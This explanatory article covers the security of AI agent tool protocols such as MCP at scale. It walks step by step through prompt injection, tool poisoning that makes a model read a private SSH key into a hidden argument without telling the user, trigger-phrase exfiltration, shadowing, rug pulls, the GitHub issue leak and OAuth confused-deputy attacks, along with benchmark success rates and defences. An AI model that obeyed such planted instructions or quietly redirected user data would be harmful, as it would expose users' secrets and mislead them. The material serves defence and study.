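# Security of agent tool protocols such as MCP at millions of requests a day

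## How an AI agent calls a tool, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software does it. A model on its own only produces text. To read a calendar, search a mailbox or change a file, it needs tools, which are functions that other programs offer and that the model can request by name. A tool protocol defines the format of those requests and replies. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was calling it the de facto standard in its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), with users in finance, law, software development and other industries. The security problems follow fairly directly from MCP's purpose, which is to let a text-predicting program use somebody's credentials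 to act on systems that hold private data.

### Why one protocol

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an assistant to read Slack messages had to write code connecting that assistant to Slack, then do the work again for the next assistant. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says the new standard was needed because every new data source required its own custom implementation. David Soria Parra, who created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, gave a more personal reason in a Stack Overflow podcast interview, *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026). Soria Parra was tired of copying code and documents into a chat window and copying the answers back out.

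Connecting ten AI applications to fifty services takes 500 connectors, one for each pair. If every application and service implements one shared protocol instead, developers need only 60 implementations. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes plugin systems such as OpenAI's as a halfway stage, because they standardized how developers described a tool but tied them to one vendor's models. The paper also warns that when products share an interface, an attacker who finds a trick that works against one can try it on all the others.

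Much of the resulting use is not publicly visible. In *Building MCP servers in the real world*, Orosz and Nilsson (2025) gathered accounts from 46 software engineers, who had agents complete tickets from a task tracker, look up errors in production logs, or answer questions such as how many people signed up last week. Jeremiah Lowin, who created a popular framework for building MCP servers, told them that the median user wants to reach their own company's data warehouse. So the typical tool connects to internal business data, though public catalogs of servers may suggest otherwise.

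### One request, step by step

MCP connects the AI application that the user sees, called the host, to programs that offer tools, called servers. The host could be Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and it might use one server for a calendar and another for a mailbox. It connects to servers through components inside it called clients, and it creates a separate client for each server, according to the official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

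Suppose an employee types "prepare me for my 3 pm meeting" into a host that has a calendar server and a mail server attached. The calendar client has already sent its server a message called `tools/list`, which asks what tools are available. The reply, shortened here, has this form:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "tools": [{
      "name": "list_events",
      "description": "List the user's calendar events between two times, with attendees and notes.",
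      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "start": { "type": "string" },
          "end": { "type": "string" }
        },
        "required": ["start", "end"]
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

The `description` field holds the tool description, ordinary English that tells the model what the tool does. The `inputSchema` field sets out which arguments the tool accepts. The host collects entries like this from every attached server and puts them in front of the model together with the employee's request. The model has no calendar, but the list contains a tool that would supply one, so it outputs a request to run `list_events` for the right hour. The host picks up that output, and the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message (again without some routine metadata):

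```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": {
      "start": "2026-12-07T15:00",
      "end": "2026-12-07T16:00"
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments, queries the calendar and returns text describing, for example, a budget review with a supplier, three attendees and a note from the organizer. A request and its result together are a tool call. The host adds the result to the model's context, the running text the model works from. The model may then request a mailbox search for the supplier's name, and the same cycle runs through the mail client and the mail server. After perhaps four tool calls, none of which the employee specified, the model writes a briefing in response to the one line the employee typed.

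The `tools/call` message contains a tool's name and arguments, but not the reason for the call. This omission is partly deliberate. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the official specification, specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. This protects privacy, but it also gives the operator of a mail server little information about why a call was made. A search for "invoice" looks the same whether the user wanted it or something the model had just read prompted it.

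The separation between servers is also weaker than it looks on a diagram, because calendar text and mail text end up in the same context and the model can copy from one into a call to the other. Soria Parra told Stack Overflow that working groups were considering stricter rules for this reason. For instance, a client that handles healthcare data might be allowed to connect only to the server that supplies it.

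Human approval is the obvious safeguard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page on tools, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that applications show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation. However, MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level, according to the project's own documentation, which the NSA quotes. Even when an application asks for confirmation, someone who has to approve four calls for every question will probably stop reading them.

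### Where the server runs, and whose credentials it uses

A local server runs on the user's own machine. The host starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that operating systems give every program. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that such a server runs under the user's identity and can reach the user's files, and that outsiders cannot contact it over a network. The main danger is the software itself. In the Stack Overflow interview, Soria Parra said that a local server, like any package a programmer downloads, can do anything, usually with no sandbox (a restricted environment) to contain it.

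A remote server runs on a company's computers and receives messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web. It typically serves many clients at once. The user has nothing to install, but anyone who finds the address can send a message, so the server needs to check who is calling, and not all servers do. Padilla points out that popular cloud platforms give a new server a public address without requiring any login, and that a stranger can then call `tools/list` to get a machine-readable list of what the server can do.

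Callers usually prove who they are with an API key or an OAuth token. An API key is a fixed secret string that grants access to a service, usually until someone replaces it. An OAuth token is a revocable credential that lets one program act for a user in another service, within stated permissions. For example, an employee logs in at a calendar company and agrees that an assistant may read events, and the company issues a token that allows only that. Either credential usually works for whoever holds it, so a thief has the same access as the rightful holder until somebody notices. The NSA observed in May 2026 that authorization in MCP was optional, and that the core specification did not require tokens to expire or be replaced regularly.

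Registries are catalogs where users find MCP servers to install or connect to, such as the official MCP Registry or the commercial site Smithery. Some have curators, while others list nearly any server.

A gateway is a checkpoint between agents and servers that can authenticate, filter, limit and log tool calls. Companies like gateways because they can handle logins in one place. Since July 2026, remote calls also include the requested tool's name in the HTTP header, so a gateway can apply its rules without opening the message body, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

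A hosted connector platform is a company that runs tool servers for many customers and usually stores the credentials they need. Customers don't have to run the servers themselves, but they share a blast radius, which is the set of accounts, data and services that a break-in at one component exposes.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Anyone who can send the employee an invitation can write the organizer's note that the calendar server returns. Suppose the note tells AI assistants to find the latest contract in the mailbox and email a copy to an outside address. The model reads this in the same context as the employee's request and may comply. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions by placing them in text the model will read. The attacker needs no password and doesn't have to break into the host or either server.

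*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) groups prompt injection with the SQL injection attacks that have troubled websites for decades, because in both an attacker gets a computer to mistake data for commands. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, a visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the query does.

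In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks misleads defenders. A website can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as an instruction. This works because a database processes commands and data differently. A language model processes both as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The employee's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's note are all part of that sequence.

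Developers can wrap outside text in markers, train models to prioritize the user's instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. Each of these lowers the odds of a successful attack. But they all add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying system lacks, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this vulnerability as completely as parameterized queries fixed SQL injection. Filters for known phrases are considered the least effective, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

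David C prefers another old idea, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for somebody who lacks that authority. For example, a payroll reporting service can read every salary in a company. A clerk who is allowed to see only their own team's salaries requests a report that includes the director's. The service checks its own access to the director's record but not the clerk's, and prints the salary. A programmer can fix this by adding the missing check.

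In the meeting example, the agent is the deputy. It holds the employee's token for the mailbox and uses it on behalf of whoever wrote the invitation. The model has no equivalent check because it has no reliable record of whose authority each word carried, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The mail server receives a well-formed request with a valid token from an authorized user.

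The remaining option is to limit the damage. David C reports a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant that has read a stranger's invitation would lose the ability to send mail or open contracts. The rule is sound, and software outside the model can enforce it, but it would make the assistant much less useful. Preparing for a meeting consists largely of reading what other people wrote, so the assistant would lose its tools at about the time it needed them.

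People disagree about how much of this is the protocol's fault. Soria Parra told Stack Overflow that much of the security trouble blamed on MCP is inherent in language models, and that MCP amplifies it. Padilla attributes several of the weaknesses, including hostile text in tool descriptions, to MCP's design. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, two years before MCP, which supports Soria Parra's view of the root cause. But an injection into a chatbot without tools can do little more than produce a bad answer. MCP exposes the model to more text from strangers and connects it to systems that its errors can affect, and that added risk is attributable to the protocol and to the people who deploy it.

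### Three threats

The invitation is an example of an outsider attacking the agent's user. This kind of attacker works through text that the model reads or through a malicious server that the user has installed. Because the tool calls carry the user's valid credentials, the evidence is mostly in the incoming text and in the mismatch between what the user wanted and what the agent did. The host can see both, but a server can usually see neither.

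An outsider can also attack the server or the platform directly, without involving a model. Padilla assumes an attacker who has no account or source code and sends HTTP requests to a public address. The attacker tries to list the tools, reach internal systems behind the server, run commands on the server, or extract credentials. These are conventional attacks that leave conventional traces, such as malformed requests and failed logins. The NSA wants operators to log these traces, but many implementations don't. On a hosted connector platform, the victims may include every customer whose credentials the company holds.

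Customers can also misuse tools without tricking the model or breaking in. For example, someone could open an account, connect an agent, and use ordinary search and messaging tools to harvest personal data or send fraudulent mail. Each call may be authorized and look harmless, but the harm lies in the purpose or combined effect of the calls. Gaire and colleagues describe a similar threat within companies, where an insider uses a legitimate agent to reach confidential files.

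These threats can overlap. For example, an outsider who steals tokens from a platform will look like a customer from then on. But detecting each threat requires different evidence, and a detector that works well against one may be useless against another.

### Measuring a detector

Volume matters because an event with odds of one in a million turns up about once a day on a server that handles a million calls a day, and people can read only a sample of them. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and the usual way to describe its performance is with recall, the false-positive rate and precision. Take 1,000 tool calls, of which 10 are attacks, and a detector that flags 108 of them:

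| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All calls | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless calls that it flags, 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are real attacks, 9 of 108, or about 8%.

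Recall and the false-positive rate are properties of the detector on a given kind of traffic. Precision depends on how common attacks are as well. If *p* is the share of calls that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If engineers cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.1%, and kept recall at 90%, but only one call in 100,000 were an attack, precision would be about 0.9%, or one real attack for every 112 flagged calls. At a million calls a day, the detector would catch nine of the ten daily attacks and raise about a thousand false alarms.

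## Late 2024 to 2025: attacks through tool descriptions and tool results

MCP's early security model relied largely on users to decide whether they trusted a server's maker before approving the server. From then on, the host passed the model whatever the server supplied. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on April 1, 2025 by the security researchers Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, pointed out that this approach assumed tool descriptions were trustworthy and benign.

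Programmers take a similar risk whenever they install a software package. A package does its damage through code, which a suspicious user can at least inspect. An MCP server can also do damage through the text it sends to the model, even if its code is harmless.

### Tool poisoning

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer built a server with one tool, and the tool's code only added two numbers. The tool also accepted a third argument, a piece of text called a side note. In the tool's description, they told the model to fill this argument with the contents of two files from the user's computer. One was the host's list of MCP servers, which often includes credentials for them, and the other was a private SSH key, which programmers use to log in to other machines. They also wrote that the tool would fail otherwise, and asked the model to chat about the mathematics of addition without mentioning the files.

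The researchers connected this server to Cursor, an AI code editor, and asked for a sum. The model, which had the full description in its context, opened both files and passed their contents to the addition tool in the third argument. The malicious server received the key in a correctly formed tool call. Prompt injection placed in a tool description is called tool poisoning.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a short summary, and even its expanded view hid the full input, including the key.

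In this demonstration the model had to call the malicious tool. Three weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Jumping the line* (2025) that an attack can succeed without that call. Its example is a tool that supposedly reports on the user's workstation. The tool's description falsely claims that the operating system requires a certain prefix on every command. The prefix actually opens the user's home directory to every account on the machine. If the user later asks how much disk space is left, the model adds the prefix to an otherwise ordinary command and runs it through another tool. Claude Desktop was among the applications that complied. Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping" because the description takes effect on connection, before the user can approve or refuse a call.

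A poisoned tool description can also stay inactive until a trigger phrase appears in the conversation. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the phrase is "thank you", after which the model sends the whole conversation to the malicious server. People tend to thank an assistant at the end of a conversation, when there is the most data to steal.

### Interference between servers

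Since attached servers share one context, one server's description can change how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs called this shadowing and tested it with two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that offered to add numbers. The addition tool's description falsely claimed that, for technical reasons, all outgoing mail had to go to a particular address, from which the system would forward it.

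When the user asked Cursor to email somebody, the model called the trusted server's mail tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. Nothing in the call would have made the mail server reject it. The malicious server received no call, so an investigator would have found nothing in its traffic. The agent never mentioned the changed address, which was visible only in the recipient field of the tool call.

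A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed an untrusted server using the same kind of influence to take a user's message history through a trusted WhatsApp server. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this because the agent could already read the messages.

### Rug pulls

After a user approves a server, the server can change its tool descriptions by returning different text the next time the client sends `tools/list`. A host that asks for approval only at installation will pass the new descriptions to the model without telling the user. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull and compared it to attacks on the Python Package Index, where attackers have uploaded packages and later added malicious code to them.

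A rug pull works particularly well with shadowing. The attacker publishes a harmless tool, waits for people to install it, and then changes its description so that the model misuses their mail server. Users see only calls to tools they trust. The attacker can also leave the description alone and change only the code that runs when the model calls the tool, which is harder to catch.

### Injection through a tool result

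All of these attacks need a malicious server, or a legitimate one that has changed owners. But an attacker can also work without such a server, by using content that a legitimate server returns, like the organizer's note in the meeting example. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on May 26, 2025, describes the best-known early case.

GitHub hosts code in public and private repositories, and outsiders can usually file an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, on a public one. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes an attack on a user who has one repository of each kind and works through Claude Desktop and GitHub's own MCP server. The server acts on the user's account, so the agent can reach both repositories. The attacker files an issue on the public one, complaining that the project's author deserves wider recognition and asking the reader to go through the introductory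 files of all the author's repositories and write a new chapter. When the agent looks at the open issues, it receives this text as a tool result. The model treats the text as a task, reads the private repository, and leaks what it finds.

The server worked correctly throughout, because it was meant to deliver the text of the issue. Beurer-Kellner and a colleague, Marco Milanta, therefore described the problem as architectural rather than a flaw in the server's code, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

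GitHub (2025) responded in August by scanning tool calls that involve public repositories, both reads and writes, for credentials so that it can prevent leaks. Many credentials are easy to detect because they have a recognizable format. But a description of an unannounced project, copied from a private repository, looks like any other prose and would probably get through.

### How often the attacks worked in 2025

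The spring disclosures proved that the attacks were possible on particular products. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often tool poisoning succeeds. They took 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers, used language models to draft poisoned descriptions to place alongside those tools, and checked the drafts by hand. They report 1,348 test cases, but their breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497, which is also the figure in *MCP-ITP* (2026), a paper that uses the same data.

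In each test, the researchers gave the model the real tools, one poisoned description and an ordinary request, then recorded which tools it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model tried to use a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, they counted the attack as failed, and such cases made up 18.9% of failed attacks. The success rates therefore exclude some cases in which the poisoned description had clearly misled the model.

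Across 20 model settings, the attack success rate averaged 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks altered one argument of a call the user had requested, as in the redirected email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the attacker's text.

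Stronger models were often more vulnerable. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the poisoned text in 14.9% of cases and the newer GPT-4o mini in 61.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, which is plausible because a poisoned description usually contains a conditional rule, such as reading a certain file before any file operation. The model has to notice that the condition applies, pick the right tool and fill in the arguments, so a weak model may be safe because it fails at one of these steps. When the researchers took bare commands from an older test of injection through tool results and put them in tool descriptions, the attack success rate fell to almost zero, apparently because the commands didn't specify when to act.

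The evidence is better for reasoning than for size. These are the average success rates for four sizes of Qwen3:

| Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every model more vulnerable. Vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with size, since the 14-billion-parameter model was the safest in both columns and the largest model was less vulnerable than the next largest.

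*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, used longer tasks on real servers, such as financial analysis and managing code repositories. Each of its 245 tasks was paired with one of 20 kinds of attack. Across 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded between 29.8% and 48.2% of the time. Tool descriptions that steered the model to a different tool worked 70.6% of the time, while other kinds of tool poisoning averaged 19.1%. The totals also include attacks on the host, such as altering the user's request on its way to the model. These succeeded 81.9% of the time, and it's hard to see how a model could have resisted many of them.

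Zong and colleagues also found that models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks (correlation −0.57). This result is suggestive, but it is based on only 13 models, the best of which completed only 21% of its tasks. Adding a safety warning before the user's request lowered the average attack success rate from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Results on newer models

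By 2026 the spread between models had become very wide. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July with 45 attack scenarios. They ran each model through 12 setups, nearly all of them frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the tools run, planted a secret file, and set up a server of their own to log anything that reached it. Some of the success rates were:

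| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

So stronger models are no longer generally easier to fool. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet fell from 14.5% in version 4.5 to 1.9% in version 5, but Mistral Large rose from 21.6% in version 2 to 43.7% in version 3. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a developer's investment in alignment predicts resistance better than a model's size or age. Their conclusion fits these numbers, though they didn't test it directly.

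About half of the attacks this study counted as successful were calls to stand-in tools that recorded the attempt and sent nothing. The planted secret verifiably reached the researchers' server in 12% of the successes. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway.

The very low rates probably overstate how safe the best models are. The scenarios are based on published attacks, which may have been in the models' training data, and a real attacker can keep rewording an attack. *MCP-ITP* describes software that automates this rewording and raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 54.0% to 72.5%.

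In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT-5.5 and measured much higher attack success rates. Descriptions that invented a prerequisite call succeeded 80% of the time, and those that altered the user's arguments succeeded 66.7% of the time. An unnecessary extra call is a milder outcome than a stolen secret, which may explain part of the gap. Rug pulls succeeded in 56.3% of trials on average across the nine models they tested. The rates from these tests are hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the researchers used and what they counted as success.

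Newer models are better at resisting some attacks that rely on persuasive wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models with three newer ones on tools that web pages offer to agents. Of five attacks that relied on how the attacker framed a tool, three had success rates 13 to 18 percentage points lower on the newer models, one stayed the same, and one never worked on any model. Attacks that needed only the tool's presence still succeeded at least 94% of the time.

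### Approval prompts and scanners

Bad interface design was part of the problem in the Cursor demonstration. If the dialog had shown the whole argument, a careful user would have seen a private key in what should have been a sum. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full descriptions, with the parts meant for the model clearly marked.

But asking the user to confirm each tool call comes too late to prevent line jumping, because the tool description is already influencing the model. Trail of Bits adds that many code editors let users turn confirmation off, and that people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know well, so they would have trouble spotting a harmful addition to an unfamiliar command. Beurer-Kellner and Milanta thought careful checking would have stopped the GitHub attack, but suspected many users choose "always allow". The confirmation prompt also doesn't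 show why the model is making the call, so a user who noticed a strange email address would not learn that it came from a tool for adding numbers.

Scanning is meant to catch malicious text before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for commands combined with tool names or web addresses, for encoded text and for unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, a recall of 44%, and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, a false-positive rate of 7.2%. Six of the nine false alarms contained instructions to use a neighboring tool instead, which are normal in helpful documentation but also look like a shadowing attack. Some of the attacks it missed were in another language, some read like company policy, and some weren't in the description at all.

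A language model can scan for meaning rather than patterns. Birhan and colleagues had one read the user's request, each tool description on registration and every tool result, and average success across eight attack types fell from 80.6% to 41.2%. Their detailed results for tool poisoning show little sign of protection, though each figure comes from only 20 runs. With the scanner reading only descriptions and results, attacks that invented a prerequisite call succeeded 75% of the time, the same as without it, and the success rate of attacks that altered arguments fell from 55% to 50%. The scanner also read each description only once, so it would have missed a later rug pull, whereas a classifier that monitors live traffic has another chance to detect the attack at every call.

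### What a hash can catch

The standard defense against rug pulls is pinning. When the user approves a server, the host stores a hash of each tool's description and input schema. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing a single character of the text produces a different one. Whenever the server sends its tool list again, the host recomputes the hashes and blocks any tool whose hash doesn't match until someone has reviewed the change. This takes almost no computing power and catches every rug pull that changes a description or schema.

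Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits both recommended this in April 2025. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks they tested in July 2026 did this or validated descriptions in any other way. They sent five reports about this and related weaknesses to the organizations responsible, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's own software kit answered that hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass descriptions on exactly as supplied. Microsoft answered that its AutoGen framework "explicitly documents MCP servers as trusted", so the early assumption was now written policy despite the demonstrations against it.

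Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was already poisoned when it was first pinned. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so servers that update often produce many harmless alerts, and people will start dismissing them without reading.

The deeper limit is that the hash covers only the tool's description and schema, not its code. Suppose a remote server offers a currency converter, and the operator replaces the code so that the tool returns bad rates or keeps a copy of every request. The description and schema stay the same, so the hash does too, and the client cannot see the new code.

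With a local server, the user can also pin the package version, but the tool's behavior can still change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, with every version pinned. Seven tools began to give different responses. Three were weather tools with legitimately updated content, and one recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three changed after a reinstall because they depended on a library whose version the developers had specified only as a range. Chen and colleagues saw no evidence of malice in any of them.

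### Testing behavior instead

ProbeID attempts to identify a tool by what it does. When an administrator admits a tool, the system sends it up to 512 valid inputs and stores the outputs, leaving out fields such as timestamps that always vary. Before an agent uses the tool, the system secretly picks some of those inputs at random, sends them again and compares the new outputs with the stored ones. If they differ too much, it refuses the tool. The selection has to be secret because a server that could identify the test inputs could return the expected outputs for those and still change its behavior on other inputs.

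If a tool has changed on a share *φ* of inputs, and any mismatch is enough to refuse it, then *m* random probes catch the change with probability

1 − (1 − *φ*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

32 probes catch a change that affects one input in twenty 81% of the time, but even 512 probes catch a change that affects one input in 100,000, such as a single customer's account number, only about 0.5% of the time. The check also has to allow some variation for tools whose answers naturally vary, which makes small changes harder to detect. In one test with a tolerant threshold, changes to one input in twenty went undetected on 14 of 22 tools.

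Chen and colleagues then tried the method in a working agent, on 16 tasks where they had secretly replaced the code behind some tools. The checks reduced the number of tasks that received at least one wrong value from 15 to 9. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never triggered the changed behavior. One of these tools worked on stored data that the agent had created earlier but the probes had not. The benchmark's task-success score was perfect with and without the replaced code, so it did not reveal the replacement.

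Probing also can't detect side effects. A mail tool that delivers a message properly but also sends a copy to an attacker returns the same response as before, so it passes. Each probe is a real tool call, so verifying a payment tool with 512 probes would make 512 payments. The method therefore suits tools that only read data, or copies of a tool running in a sandbox.

### Separating untrusted text from powerful tools

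The remaining defense is to remove something the attack needs, which works even if nobody recognizes the attack. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a comment on the Invariant Labs case, the programmer Willison calls the attack's three ingredients the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. If any one of them is missing, the theft fails. For example, an agent that sorts public issues could hold a token for the public repository alone, so no wording in an issue would get it into the private one. The rule about dropping privileges that David C reports has the same aim.

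Separating servers from each other isn't enough, because GitHub's server alone supplied private data, strangers' text and a way to publish. The limits have to apply to individual tools and the permissions behind them.

Line jumping makes the principle harder to apply consistently, because a third-party server's tool descriptions are untrusted text that enters the context as soon as the agent connects. Applied strictly, the principle would bar an agent connected to any such server from having both private data and a way to send it out, which would rule out much of what people use MCP for. The trifecta also covers only data theft, and a model with no way to send anything out can still follow a poisoned description and delete the user's files.

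## 2025: remote servers and the authorization rules

Restricting an agent's token to one repository only helps if the server checks tokens. A local server has little need to check them because outsiders can't contact it. It gets its API keys from its environment, the settings that an operating system gives a program at launch. The first version of MCP could also send messages over HTTP but had no authorization framework.

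In 2025 software companies began to run MCP servers for their customers. PayPal had one by early April. Asana, which makes project management software, released one on May 1. Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, launched its own that month and later warned customers that new risks were emerging. Strangers could now send requests to a server that also handled requests from many companies' agents, so the server had to check who sent each one and which company's data it could return.

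### March 2025: a login for every client

The Model Context Protocol's changelog for March 26, 2025 lists a new authorization framework based on version 2.1 of the OAuth standard. The MCP client opens the user's browser at an authorization server, where the user logs in and approves the request. The server then sends the browser back to an address that the client supplied, along with a short-lived code. The client exchanges this code with the server for an OAuth access token, which it attaches to its tool calls.

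The March authorization rules from Model Context Protocol (2025) required clients to send a token with every HTTP request, even in the middle of a session, and servers to reject invalid or expired tokens. This kept out strangers who had only found a server's address. The rules also required all clients to use PKCE, a technique that protects against an attacker who intercepts the authorization code on its way back through the browser. Before the login, the client generates a random secret and sends only a value derived from it. The client must reveal the secret to redeem the code, so a stolen code is useless on its own.

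OAuth normally expects a developer to register an application with each service in advance and receive a client ID that identifies the application to that service. This doesn't work well when users can combine any assistant with any server. Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, compares this to email, where Mozilla can't register its Thunderbird mail program with every mail server. The March rules therefore recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself on the spot. But the registration address has to accept requests from anyone, and nothing ties the new client to a known developer.

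Aaron Parecki, who directs identity standards at the login company Okta, made the more basic objection that the March rules in practice forced the MCP server to be the authorization server too, because clients looked for login details at the MCP server's own address. Parecki wanted a separate "token factory" to handle logins, with the MCP server only checking the resulting tokens, and wanted each token to work at only one server. The March rules required servers to validate tokens but did not explicitly require them to check which service a token was for.

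### June 2025: tokens that work in one place

The next revision, dated June 18, 2025, adopted Parecki's changes. Its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) classified MCP servers as resource servers, OAuth's term for programs that hold data and check tokens. Each server had to publish a small file naming the authorization server clients should use. Clients had to implement resource indicators, whose stated purpose was to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

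Suppose a company's mail server and calendar server both rely on one authorization server, whose tokens don't specify which server they are valid for. An attacker sets up a recipe server whose published file points to the same authorization server. An employee connects to it, sees the familiar company login page and approves. The client correctly sends the new token to the recipe server, and the attacker then presents it to the mail server. The token is genuine and hasn't expired, so the mail server accepts it.

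A resource indicator is the address of the server the client wants to use, which the client includes when it asks for the token. The authorization server can write this address into the token as its audience, the service that should accept it. In the example, the token would name the recipe server, and the mail server would refuse it. The June authorization page from Model Context Protocol (2025) made this check mandatory for servers that use authorization.

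The protection depends on the authorization server, which may not support resource indicators. Clients have to send the address anyway, but the MCP server may then need another way to confirm that a token was meant for it. Asana's current developer guide lists the indicator as optional. Asana gets a similar result by separating MCP applications from those that use its ordinary API. Tokens for MCP applications work only at its MCP server, so someone who steals one can't use it on the ordinary API. A developer who wants to use both has to create a second application.

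Letting servers tell clients where to log in also created a new security risk, because a client has to fetch web addresses supplied by a server it has no reason to trust yet. If the client runs inside a company's cloud account, a malicious server can supply an internal address that outsiders can't reach, including one where the cloud provider issues credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guide first published with the June revision and since updated, recommends that such clients block private network addresses and check redirects the same way.

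### Why a server must not pass a token on

Many MCP servers are a thin layer over an existing API. The easiest way to build one is to forward the client's token unchecked to the API, which decides whether to accept it. The guide calls this token passthrough, and the June rules forbid it.

The API may limit how many requests each program can make, or trust some programs more than others. With passthrough, it receives a token that it issued to another program, so it may apply the wrong rules, and its logs can attribute the MCP server's request to that program. The MCP server may also be unable to read the token, and then it can't tell its own clients apart. A thief with a stolen token can use the server as a relay for taking data out, and investigators would find misleading records at the API and uninformative ones at the server.

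Under the June rules, an MCP server may not forward the client's token to another service. If the server needs to call an API, it acts as an OAuth client itself and obtains a separate token from the API's authorization server. Each service then receives a token meant for it, and each log shows who made the request.

With separate tokens, a server that acts for 10,000 users in another company's service may end up storing 10,000 of that company's tokens. Under the March rules, such servers were already supposed to store these credentials securely. Separate tokens are therefore safer than passthrough only if the server's operator can protect the stored tokens.

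### A confused deputy, step by step

An MCP server that connects clients to another company's API is called a proxy server. Take one that gives assistants access to a file storage service. The storage service requires developers to register by hand, so the proxy's operator registered once, and the proxy uses that single client ID for all its users and all their assistants. The proxy itself accepts dynamic registration. *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this arrangement:

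1. An employee connects an assistant to the proxy. The proxy sends the employee's browser to the storage service, where the employee logs in and agrees that the proxy may read their files. The storage service leaves a cookie in the browser, a small record showing that this user has approved this client ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address the attacker controls as the place to send codes.
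3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. The employee clicks. The proxy forwards the browser to the storage service under the same client ID as before. The storage service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
5. The storage service returns a code to the proxy, which completes the login and sends a code of its own to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for an access token and can now use the proxy to read the employee's files.

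The proxy is the confused deputy. It is authorized to access the employee's files, but it uses that access for a client the employee never approved. The storage service can't distinguish this client from an approved one because it receives requests only from the proxy.

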